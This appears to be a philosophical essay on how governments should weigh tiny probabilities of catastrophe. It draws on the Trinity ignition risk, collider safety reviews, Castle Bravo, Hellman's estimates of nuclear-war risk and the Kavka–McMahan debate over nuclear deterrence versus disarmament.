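Kent's main example is the British policy on burying solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the risk of serious harm to health kept below one in 100,000 a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people, so the policy does not tolerate a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy should tolerate at most about a billionth of that probability, or 10<sup>-15</sup> a year, for a catastrophe that kills everybody. If future lives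 count as well, the loss is ten million times greater and the limit falls to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year. Kent wants the risk to be well below these limits. Compton's figure, if treated as the risk for one year, is three billion times higher than the 10<sup>-15</sup> limit.

The argument's result depends heavily on which existing policy is used as the standard. Roads in Britain kill about 1,600 people a year, and no government proposes to close them. The same reasoning applied to roads would allow a chance of killing everybody of about one in four million a year, which is hundreds of millions of times higher than the limit derived from nuclear waste. Roads may be a poor comparison because they have large benefits and most of the people at risk use them, but a weapon that might win a war has benefits too. The limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> comes from applying one of a government's strictest standards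 to everything.

The step from 10<sup>-15</sup> to 10<sup>-22</sup> also has a gap. Kent supports counting future lives fully by pointing out that the Board's guidelines protect people at any future date at least as much as people alive now. But that rule is about not poisoning whoever turns out to exist, and it does not follow that failing to exist is a harm of the same kind. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss when future generations never come about.

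Kent thinks that, if anything, expected deaths understate how bad a risk of catastrophe is, because sensible people are risk averse. A householder might pay £200 a year to insure against a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fire causing £300,000 of damage. The expected loss is only £150, so the average customer loses money, but buying the policy is reasonable because losing a house is more than a thousand times worse than losing £300. Kent similarly assumes that a million deaths are at least a million times as bad as one, and that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as its average result.

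This is plausible for extinction, since the last survivors could have rebuilt. But 10<sup>17</sup> already includes everyone who would descend from those survivors, so a planner who uses that figure and then adds a large margin for risk aversion may be counting the same loss twice. Aversion to large losses is also a reason to insure against defeat, if defeat would be a large loss. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed an alternative to expected value for some choices in which either option could lead to disaster.

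### The objections in wartime

Kent was writing about a particle collider, and some of the objections he considers are stronger when the project is a weapon.

One objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the benefits. He thinks this is partly fair, but replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for them, since 120 deaths would be too many however good the physics. By the same comparison, the Allied governments would almost certainly have gone ahead with Trinity even if it had been certain to kill 6,900 people picked at random from the whole world, because they had already ordered air raids that killed several times that many in a night. Kent's method is therefore far more permissive in a war than in a laboratory, as long as it counts only people who are already alive. He is surely right, though, that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible,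 and only a negligible risk excuses a leader from weighing it against the gain.

Another objection is that limits this strict would bring human activity to a halt. Kent calls this defeatism and says the risk can often be reduced instead. The collider's builders could have done more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, before running it at full power. In a war, people die during such delays. If a bomb is sure to end a war that kills 30,000 people a day, a month of extra checking means 900,000 more deaths. That is far too many to justify removing a risk equivalent to 6,900 expected deaths, but the delay would be worthwhile if it removed a risk equivalent to three million.

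Some people also object to using lives as the measure. Individuals take up dangerous hobbies because they care about things other than living as long as possible, and perhaps humanity may do the same. In wartime the other thing is usually freedom, which people have often thought worth dying for. Kent answers that policy counts lives because almost no other value is as widely shared or as strongly held. The break-even formula can at least take freedom into account, because whoever uses it decides how bad to rate defeat.

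The last objection is that new risks don't matter if they are smaller than the ones we face anyway. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about 10<sup>-8</sup> a year, and the impact might well wipe out humanity, so the risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-9</sup> a year. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below 10<sup>-9</sup> a year. Compton's figure fails the test badly, since it equals 3,000 years of asteroid risk at 10<sup>-9</sup> a year.

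Kent criticizes the test. He argues that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not be excused on the grounds that nobody would notice the difference, even though everyone alive today will almost certainly be dead in 120 years. The background risk from asteroids is also not fixed, because we could probably learn to deflect them.

A military version of the test would be worse, because the largest existing danger in an arms race may be the arms race itself. If new risks are acceptable whenever they are smaller than existing ones, a state that has made the world very dangerous would be allowed to make it slightly more dangerous. The idea is sensible insofar as a project might reduce an existing danger, but that reduction should then be counted as a gain, and someone has to show that it is real.

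### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

A limit as low as 10<sup>-22</sup> a year can make people doubt the method used to set it rather than the project. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives an example of what the method implies. You can donate $2,000 to provide bednets, which will certainly save one person from dying of malaria, or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic kind of matter that will be common in the very distant future. There is a minute chance that your donation makes the research succeed and that people then use it to create infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research, even if that chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

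Wilkinson calls this kind of verdict fanatical. By his definition, fanaticism holds that however small the probability, and however good the sure thing, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. For losses, this means a state should accept certain defeat, however terrible, to avoid a chance of catastrophe, however small, if the catastrophe is large enough.

It is surprisingly hard to deny that a large enough prize can justify accepting a tiny chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years, with the probability reduced by another 0.1 per cent. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you hold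 a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has to do one of these things:

- Accept the whole series of swaps (they call this recklessness).
- Refuse one of the swaps, and so turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk (timidity).
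- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They find all the options hard to believe, and think timidity about losses is especially hard to defend, because an extra year of a bad life doesn't get less bad as the years add up.

The devil's argument matters less for a decision like Compton's than it might seem, because it needs prizes far larger than anything in human history. Suppose we start with 100 million certain deaths and move to a one in a billion chance of losing 10<sup>17</sup> lives, through a series of losses, each slightly larger and slightly less likely than the last. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent, this takes about 20,700 steps, and the loss can grow by only about 0.1 per cent at each. It is not obvious that a loss 0.1 per cent larger and 0.1 per cent less likely is worse than the one before. The steps are compelling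 only when the stakes jump tenfold each time. So a planner can agree with the devil about every swap and still doubt that a one in a billion chance of extinction is as bad as 100 million deaths. To reach that conclusion, the planner has to accept that risks should be weighed by expected value.

The obvious way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad things can be. But then how close we are to the limit depends on what has happened elsewhere. If terrible things in distant galaxies had already made the universe almost as bad as it could get, killing everybody on Earth would make it only slightly worse. Beckstead and Thomas think it strange that events we can't affect should change our choices so much. Wilkinson similarly objects to letting our choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, and defends a version of this objection against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

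### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes a simpler solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He lets each person decide, within reason, which probabilities are small enough to ignore. *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a forum post about the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work, gives two historical thresholds. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that most men of that age ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768.

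Compton's limit of about 1 in 333,000 falls below both of the old thresholds, so under either one he could have ignored the risk of ending the world, whatever the bomb was for. He could even have taken that risk to settle a bet, which is hard to accept when it carries an expected 6,900 deaths, not counting future generations.

Small risks also add up. A thousand projects at Compton's limit would carry a combined risk of about 0.3 per cent, and after about 230,000 of them human extinction would be more likely than not. A state that ignored each risk separately would never see a reason to stop. The forum post describes the opposite case, in which an asteroid is approaching and we have many cheap defences, each with a very low chance of working. Somebody who ignored each small chance separately would launch no defences, although launching them all would almost certainly save the Earth.

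It is also unclear which probability should be compared with the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that we can divide any outcome into many slightly different ones, until each is improbable enough to ignore. They consider a better version of the rule, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of possible results. But Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities does not make the far future unimportant. According to the forum post's summary, she argues partly that extinction probably isn't at the extreme end, because a world worse than extinction is too likely to ignore. If she is right, a planner who follows this version cannot ignore extinction and must count an extra three-in-a-million chance of it in full.

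Intuition partly motivates these proposals, and Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, which suggests their intuitions are a poor guide to a risk of three in a million.

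A better reason for ignoring very small probabilities is that we live only once. Maximizing expected value works out well on average over many decisions, but Monton replies that nobody lives long enough for very unlikely outcomes to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when only your own life is at stake, but thinks it fails in ethics, where a vast number of people make separate decisions and the results can average out across all of them. That answer doesn't fit extinction very well, since a catastrophe that kills everyone also ends everyone else's decisions. But this hardly justifies ignoring the risk, because being unable to recover from a bad result is, if anything, a reason to take more care.

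Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between ignoring a low chance of a truly random event and ignoring a low degree of belief about how the world works. The risk that the atmosphere would burn was a matter of belief. Nitrogen either can sustain a reaction or it can't, so the figure of three in a million could only describe someone's uncertainty. Ignoring such a number is easier to defend if the evidence was never good enough to support it.

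### The future value of victory

The enormous numbers can also count in the weapon's favour. Suppose a German victory would have led to a permanent tyranny over the whole world, and that this would have been half as bad as extinction. If humanity's future is worth 10<sup>17</sup> lives, the tyranny would be as bad as losing 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The value of the future cancels when the two outcomes are compared, whether it is 10<sup>17</sup> lives or 10<sup>52</sup>, so the comparison depends only on the ratio of one half and the probabilities. Compton's three-in-a-million risk is then justified if the bomb reduced the chance of permanent tyranny by more than six in a million.

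An official who wants a weapon can easily claim six in a million. The problem resembles Pascal's Mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes a stranger who promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money now. You can't be certain that he is lying, so if you maximise expected value and put no limit on how good an outcome can be, you should pay him as long as he promises enough days. A general who says there is a small chance of the enemy ruling forever can use the same reasoning to ask for much more than a little money.

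Extinction is permanent, however, whereas a conquering regime might collapse. Perhaps the regime would have a 1 in 100 chance of lasting forever, and would do negligible harm compared with the loss of humanity's whole future if it collapsed. On those assumptions, the expected badness of defeat falls from 1/2 to 1/200 of the badness of extinction, and the bomb would have to cut the chance of defeat by six in 10,000, a hundred times more than before. That is still a small reduction to expect from a decisive weapon in an evenly balanced war.

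Victory can also have bad long-term effects. Kent admits that a collider might lead to a discovery that benefits a vast number of future people, and that this possibility partly offsets the risk of catastrophe, but adds that it might equally lead to something terrible. The atomic bomb, for example, helped to end one war but made it possible for the next one to kill most of humanity. Anyone who counts the future that an Allied victory protected as a benefit of the bomb should also count the danger that nuclear weapons have posed to that future ever since.

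A planner must count lives and treat small probabilities in the same way on both sides of the comparison. If the planner counts only living people in the cost of a catastrophe but includes future generations in the cost of defeat, the death of everyone on Earth counts as 2.3 billion lives lost and defeat as half of 10<sup>17</sup>. Defeat then comes out about 20 million times worse, and almost any weapon would be acceptable. The opposite mistake, counting 10<sup>17</sup> lives against the weapon and only the war dead in its favour, would rule out almost any weapon. Similarly, a planner who dismisses a three in a million chance of burning the atmosphere must also dismiss a three in a million chance that the bomb saves the world from permanent tyranny.

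## Can such a small probability be known?

The calculations so far took the chance of catastrophe as given, but a government today would presumably ask its physicists to work it out. Suppose they report that a new weapon has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. Should the government believe them?

### When the calculation might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it should not take the figure at face value. The physicists have worked out the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound, and arguments that look sound sometimes contain mistakes. The overall chance has to allow for both possibilities:

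P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. The terms are:

- P(X), the overall chance of catastrophe, which is what the government wants to know.
- P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the physicists' figure.
- P(A), the chance that the argument is sound.
- P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.
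- P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed.

In the example, P(X | A) is 10<sup>-9</sup>. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first half of the formula comes to just under 10<sup>-9</sup>, and the second half to 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10<sup>-5</sup>. The overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the physicists' figure.

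Almost all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a smaller calculated figure would barely lower it. If the physicists had reported one in a trillion, or zero, the total would still be about one in 100,000. Bethe's statement that ignition was "simply impossible" amounts to saying that P(X | A) is zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> when speaking about the chance that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure that an argument in physics contains no mistake.

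The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A). In their version of the example, Ord and colleagues set it at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 and get an overall chance of about one in a million. Compton's limit of three in a million falls between the results these two values give, so whether this weapon would meet the limit depends on P(X | not A), which nobody has calculated.

None of this matters much when the calculated risk is high, because the correction might only turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. This applies to arguments about AI, where *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

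### How often scientists are wrong

Ord and colleagues think that putting the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000 is rather optimistic. They cite a study which found that biomedical journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. As evidence on arithmetic slips, Ord and colleagues note that hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

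This evidence is only loosely related to safety reports. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, and many may not have affected any conclusion. Ord and colleagues accept that physics may be more reliable than applied fields. But a long argument can go wrong in many places. The paper that used supernovae to bound the risk from the Brookhaven collider needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the paper was meant to exclude. One in 1,000 is only a guess, but a sensible one, at the chance of error in a careful argument.

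Arithmetic is the easiest part of an estimate to check because someone else can redo it. Mistakes are harder to find in the theory or in the model, the simplified picture of the particular case. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and heat conduction to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet, so redoing his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

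### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test.

The gap came from the fuel. About 40 per cent of its lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7. The designers were counting on neutrons to turn the lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and expected the lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But the fusion reactions gave off very fast neutrons, and according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, these split lithium-7 into tritium and helium. The bomb therefore made far more tritium than the designers had planned.

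Physicists had only just begun to measure these reactions properly. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) notes that one of the first journal papers on them came out on the day of the test. That journal paper's estimate for one route from lithium-7 to tritium was about a seventh of the modern value, so it would have given the designers little warning.

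Ord and colleagues classify Bravo as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory but left out an important reaction. The last page of LA-602 leaves open the possibility of a similar omission.

The designers did better than the usual story suggests, however. Their estimate of the yield was wrong by a factor of two or more, but their upper limit roughly held. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) write in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". Eleven days before the test, Los Alamos had sent the task force an upper limit of about that size. It did not expect the bomb to reach that limit but wanted the safety plans to allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told planners to position aircraft on the assumption that the yield might be even higher. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US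 defense agency, so they had some reason to defend the designers, but they cite a dated telegram.

The task force's judgement about fallout was worse. At a briefing around midnight before the test, its commanders concluded from the winds that no fallout should reach the atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik, but it arrived within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because the mushroom cloud would have been nearly as big. The planners had allowed a generous margin on the yield, but this did not protect the islanders from a mistake about where the fallout would go.

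### A comfortable margin

Experts can also misjudge whether a bound is low enough. In 1999 the director of the Brookhaven laboratory asked four physicists whether its new collider, RHIC, could destroy the Earth. *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) considered several dangers, including strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might consume the planet. The physicists thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster. As further evidence, they cited the Moon's survival through billions of years of similar collisions between cosmic rays and its surface.

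The strength of the evidence from the Moon's survival depends on what one assumes about strangelets. Using three sets of assumptions, the panel calculated bounds on the risk of about 2 in 10 billion, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life. Another group of physicists, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found that a traditional version of the Moon argument excluded only risks above about one in a thousand over five years. According to Kent, the panel described its two weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone comes to 600,000 expected deaths. Kent writes that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure.

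In 2015 he offered a guess at what had gone wrong. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a large risk from the collider, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the same physics would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e<sup>-10,000</sup>, or practically zero, which makes the margin look enormous. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

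The panel dropped the reassuring words after Kent criticised them. In its revised report, it lowered each bound about tenfold and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, though, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised case.

### If the argument fails

Neither of these mistakes came close to ending the world, and most mistakes in safety arguments would not. Finding an error in the proof that a bridge is safe does not weaken the bridge. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised panel report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, makes this point about the Moon. Someone can always invent assumptions that make the Moon's survival irrelevant, but those assumptions "would not make dangerous strangelet production at RHIC more likely".

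On this view, P(X | not A) should usually be close to the probability of catastrophe before anyone made the safety argument. If that probability was 1 in 100, the earlier example stands. If it was one in a million, the second half of the formula shrinks to one in a billion, and the overall chance is only about two in a billion. A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can therefore lower the estimated probability of catastrophe by at most a factor of a thousand.

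The history of the collider argument gives the reply some support. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in using the Earth's survival as evidence: if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to discuss it. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument. After correcting the flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the correction did not reveal a serious danger.

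The reply is right that the 1 in 100 in the example needs to be justified. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* argues more generally that anyone who gives a strange and implausible claim a substantial probability should support it with extensive argument. But a starting probability of one in a million needs support too. People may have run many thousands of new physics experiments without disaster, but that record is too short to show by itself that the next experiment has less than a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. That support has to come from other arguments, which might also be wrong. The panel could do without the Moon argument because it had separate theoretical grounds, but Kent warns that the two were not fully independent, since the Moon bounds also relied on theory.

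The reply is weaker for weapons than for colliders. Cosmic rays have been colliding with the Moon for billions of years, but there was no natural precedent for an atomic bomb exploding in air. The Berkeley group also had good reason in 1942 to take Teller's question about nitrogen seriously. And some flaws do increase the danger. When designers overlook a reaction that releases energy, as they did at Bravo, the explosion will be larger than they expect.

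Adding a second, independent argument can make a risk estimate more reliable than refining the first argument would. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider by Steven Giddings and Mangano for this reason. The study argues that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they probably could not shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays should then already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If both arguments failed, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. Real arguments share assumptions, so the true chance would be higher.

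### Risks that repeat

A government that keeps a dangerous policy for decades runs the risk again every year. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent.

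Experts have overlooked this as well. Kent reports that the physicists who derived the supernova bound, 2 in 100 million over ten years, said it meant the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk in each of those 50 million decades were as high as the bound and independent of the others, the Earth would have about a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed in that time.

Risks add up like this only if each year or test brings a new chance of disaster. The chance of igniting the air mostly reflected uncertainty about a fixed fact, whether such a bomb could do it. Once one bomb had gone off without igniting the air, a second identical bomb in similar air added very little risk. A much larger bomb would have made the outcome uncertain again. The danger of nuclear war is closer to a new risk each year, since new crises keep arising and different people handle them.

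### The yearly risk of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, has tried to estimate that danger. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts from a method that engineers use for accidents that have not happened yet. They break the accident into a chain of steps and look at how often the early steps have already occurred. Before a Concorde crashed in July 2000, for example, the aircraft had never had a fatal accident. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. After a puncture, bad luck was enough to bring about the last two steps, a fire and a crash.

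Nuclear crises have gone through some of the steps in similar chains of events. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain gave orders to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks it would not be unreasonable to put the chance of its being used at around 25 per cent, since one of the two officers wanted to use it, but a sample of two officers is very weak evidence for a probability.

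Hellman uses a cruder method for the overall risk. He puts the likely ceiling at 10 per cent a year, because at that rate the world would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going 66 years without a nuclear war, as it had when he wrote. He puts the likely floor at 0.1 per cent, because at that rate deterrence could last about a thousand years, long enough for fifteen crises like the Cuban one, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. He settles on about 1 per cent, with a range from a third of 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Over an 85-year lifetime, that range gives a 25 to 92 per cent chance of nuclear war.

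The floor depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and President Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about that. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled thinking there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange. If such a crisis comes once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year, but Bundy's imply only 0.015 per cent, well below Hellman's floor. Hellman points out that the Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure is too low, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

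The years of peace do not settle the dispute either. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war is about 52 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 94 per cent, so the record is consistent with both rates. The rate of major crises comes from a single example. Hellman also assumes a constant risk for the future, although he thinks one month in 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of the danger since 1955. He uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for simplicity, though he accepts that a war might stay limited. A limited war might not be a catastrophe on the scale of the others discussed here.

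Hellman rightly argues that even a very rough figure is useful, because the question is whether the world can rely on deterrence indefinitely. Even by Bundy's odds, a child born today has about a 1.3 per cent chance of experiencing a nuclear war, and the yearly risk is fifteen times the limit British regulators set for burying nuclear waste.

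## What if defeat would itself be a disaster?

Hellman's figures describe the danger of keeping nuclear weapons, but a country that gives them up may be in danger too. During the Cold War, many people in the West feared that if the United States disarmed alone, the Soviet Union would use its own weapons to dominate the world. A government facing such a rival risks disaster whether it keeps its weapons or gives them up.

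### Kavka's choice

Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, calls this the "deter-or-disarm choice". He simplifies it to two superpowers and ignores every other nuclear state. One superpower can keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, or it can give them all up without waiting for its rival. He treats this as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster and a greater risk of a lesser one:

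| | Nuclear war (graver disaster) | Domination by the rival (lesser disaster) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear weapons | Smaller risk | Very unlikely |
| Disarm alone | Very unlikely | Greater risk |

Kavka's argument applies when nobody has reliable figures for how likely or how bad each disaster would be, so the government cannot compare expected values or calculate a break-even probability. People may be confident that nuclear war would be worse than domination, and that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, but not know by how much. Kavka calls this two-dimensional uncertainty.

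Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it needs no probabilities. The worst outcome of deterrence is nuclear war, which is worse than domination, the worst outcome of disarmament, so under maximin the government should disarm. Kavka rejects this rule as well, because it ignores probability even though the government knows which disaster is more likely. A patient who followed maximin would refuse an operation with a one in a million chance of killing him and choose a drug that was almost certain to leave him blind. Maximin also gives no answer if there is any chance of an all-out nuclear war after disarmament, because then the worst outcome is the same either way.

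Kavka's alternative is the disaster avoidance principle, which McMahan (1986) quotes in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. According to this principle, a person choosing between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty should take the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". It applies only if every option carries a risk of disaster and the chooser lacks reliable figures but is confident about which disaster is worse and which is more likely. A government following it should keep its nuclear weapons if nuclear war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, even though nuclear war would be the worse disaster. Kavka concludes that deterrence is permissible from a utilitarian point of view, which does not settle whether it is wrong to threaten civilians at all.

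McMahan found a gap in this argument. Each option carries both risks, so there are four probabilities to compare instead of two. Suppose deterrence brings a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 3 per cent chance of surrender under threat, while disarmament brings a 5 per cent chance of domination and a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. Deterrence looks safer if we compare only its risk of war with disarmament's risk of domination, but the total risk is 7 per cent with weapons and 6 per cent without.

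Kavka can be sure without figures that deterrence has the smaller total only if he also assumes that nuclear war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts this because the Soviet Union would have little reason to launch an all-out attack on a country that had disarmed, and because the strongest supporters of deterrence had argued that small weaknesses in the American arsenal might let the Soviets force a surrender.

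### Two per cent against ten

Suppose, leaving aside smaller risks, that deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of human extinction and disarmament a 10 per cent chance of conquest. Strictly, the disaster avoidance principle doesn't apply to anyone who trusts these numbers, but the numbers make it easier to see what the principle commits a government to.

By Kavka's principle, the government should keep its weapons, because a 2 per cent chance of extinction is smaller than a 10 per cent chance of conquest. Expected value gives the same answer if conquest would be more than a fifth as bad as extinction. If conquest would be half as bad, for example, the expected loss is 2 per cent of the badness of extinction with weapons and 5 per cent without. But if conquest would be only a hundredth as bad, the expected loss without weapons falls to 0.1 per cent, and the expected loss with them is twenty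 times greater. Kavka's principle favours keeping the weapons in both cases. It would still favour keeping them if the chance of extinction were 9.9 per cent, though very few people would choose that over a 10 per cent chance of conquest.

The obvious objection is that extinction and conquest are too unequal to be added together. Someone might reasonably accept a 2 per cent chance of death to avoid a 10 per cent chance of total paralysis, because either would end the life he has now, but almost nobody would accept that risk to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing a finger.

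Kavka can answer that anyone who knows extinction to be a hundred times worse than conquest is no longer uncertain in the way his principle requires. This is correct, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a government may be sure that extinction is far worse without having a number for it, just as anyone can tell that a lorry weighs more than ten bicycles without weighing either.

Kavka has a better answer, because the policy he defends against disarmament is "minimum deterrence", which he thinks is far better than the policies the superpowers followed. McMahan, who uses a similar term for the smallest arsenal that guarantees deterrence, agrees that such a policy would make a nuclear war less likely to cause extinction. Nuclear war and defeat would then be closer in size as disasters. With the arsenals of the time, Kavka thought that retaliation might put enough fallout, ash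 and dust into the air to destroy the human race.

Critics of deterrence weighed the disasters differently. In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) compares the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides would use nuclear weapons, with the most likely kind after American disarmament, in which only one side could. He argues that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives matter most, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament. Lackey did not believe the two-sided war was that unlikely, so he concluded that utilitarians should condemn deterrence in its existing form. In the example above, extinction is one-fifth as likely as conquest, so a government that applied Lackey's ratio would disarm.

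However, the ratio counts only deaths, so it omits the harm disarmament would do if it let a rival win by threats alone. Many supporters of deterrence feared that outcome most. Lackey notes that he considered nuclear blackmail and other effects in longer works. He and Kavka may also disagree less than it appears, since Lackey was condemning the deterrence of his day and Kavka was defending a smaller version.

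Lackey and Kavka do disagree about how much risk a threat of retaliation may carry. Lackey thinks a government must be nearly certain that it will never have to carry out the threat, because retaliation would be so terrible. Kavka replies that the acceptable risk also depends on how terrible an act the threat prevents. He is right, but that means the sizes of the two disasters matter, and his own principle leaves them out.

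McMahan proposes a rule that does take account of size. Under this rule, a policy is better if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a much less bad one, as long as the rise is not significantly larger than the fall and other bad effects do not outweigh the benefit. The rule doesn't favour disarmament in the example, because disarmament raises the chance of conquest five times as much as it lowers the chance of extinction.

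McMahan's case for disarmament therefore depends on disputing figures like these. He thought nuclear war was quite likely under deterrence, partly because false alarms were common and each side was building weapons that could be used to strike first. He also thought nuclear blackmail would be a bad bet for the Soviets, because it would push the United States and other countries to build nuclear weapons. Even if the blackmail succeeded, the Soviet Union would have to control a large country united against Soviet communism. He admits that how much disarmament would raise the chance of domination is "a matter of speculation", which rather supports Kavka's starting point.

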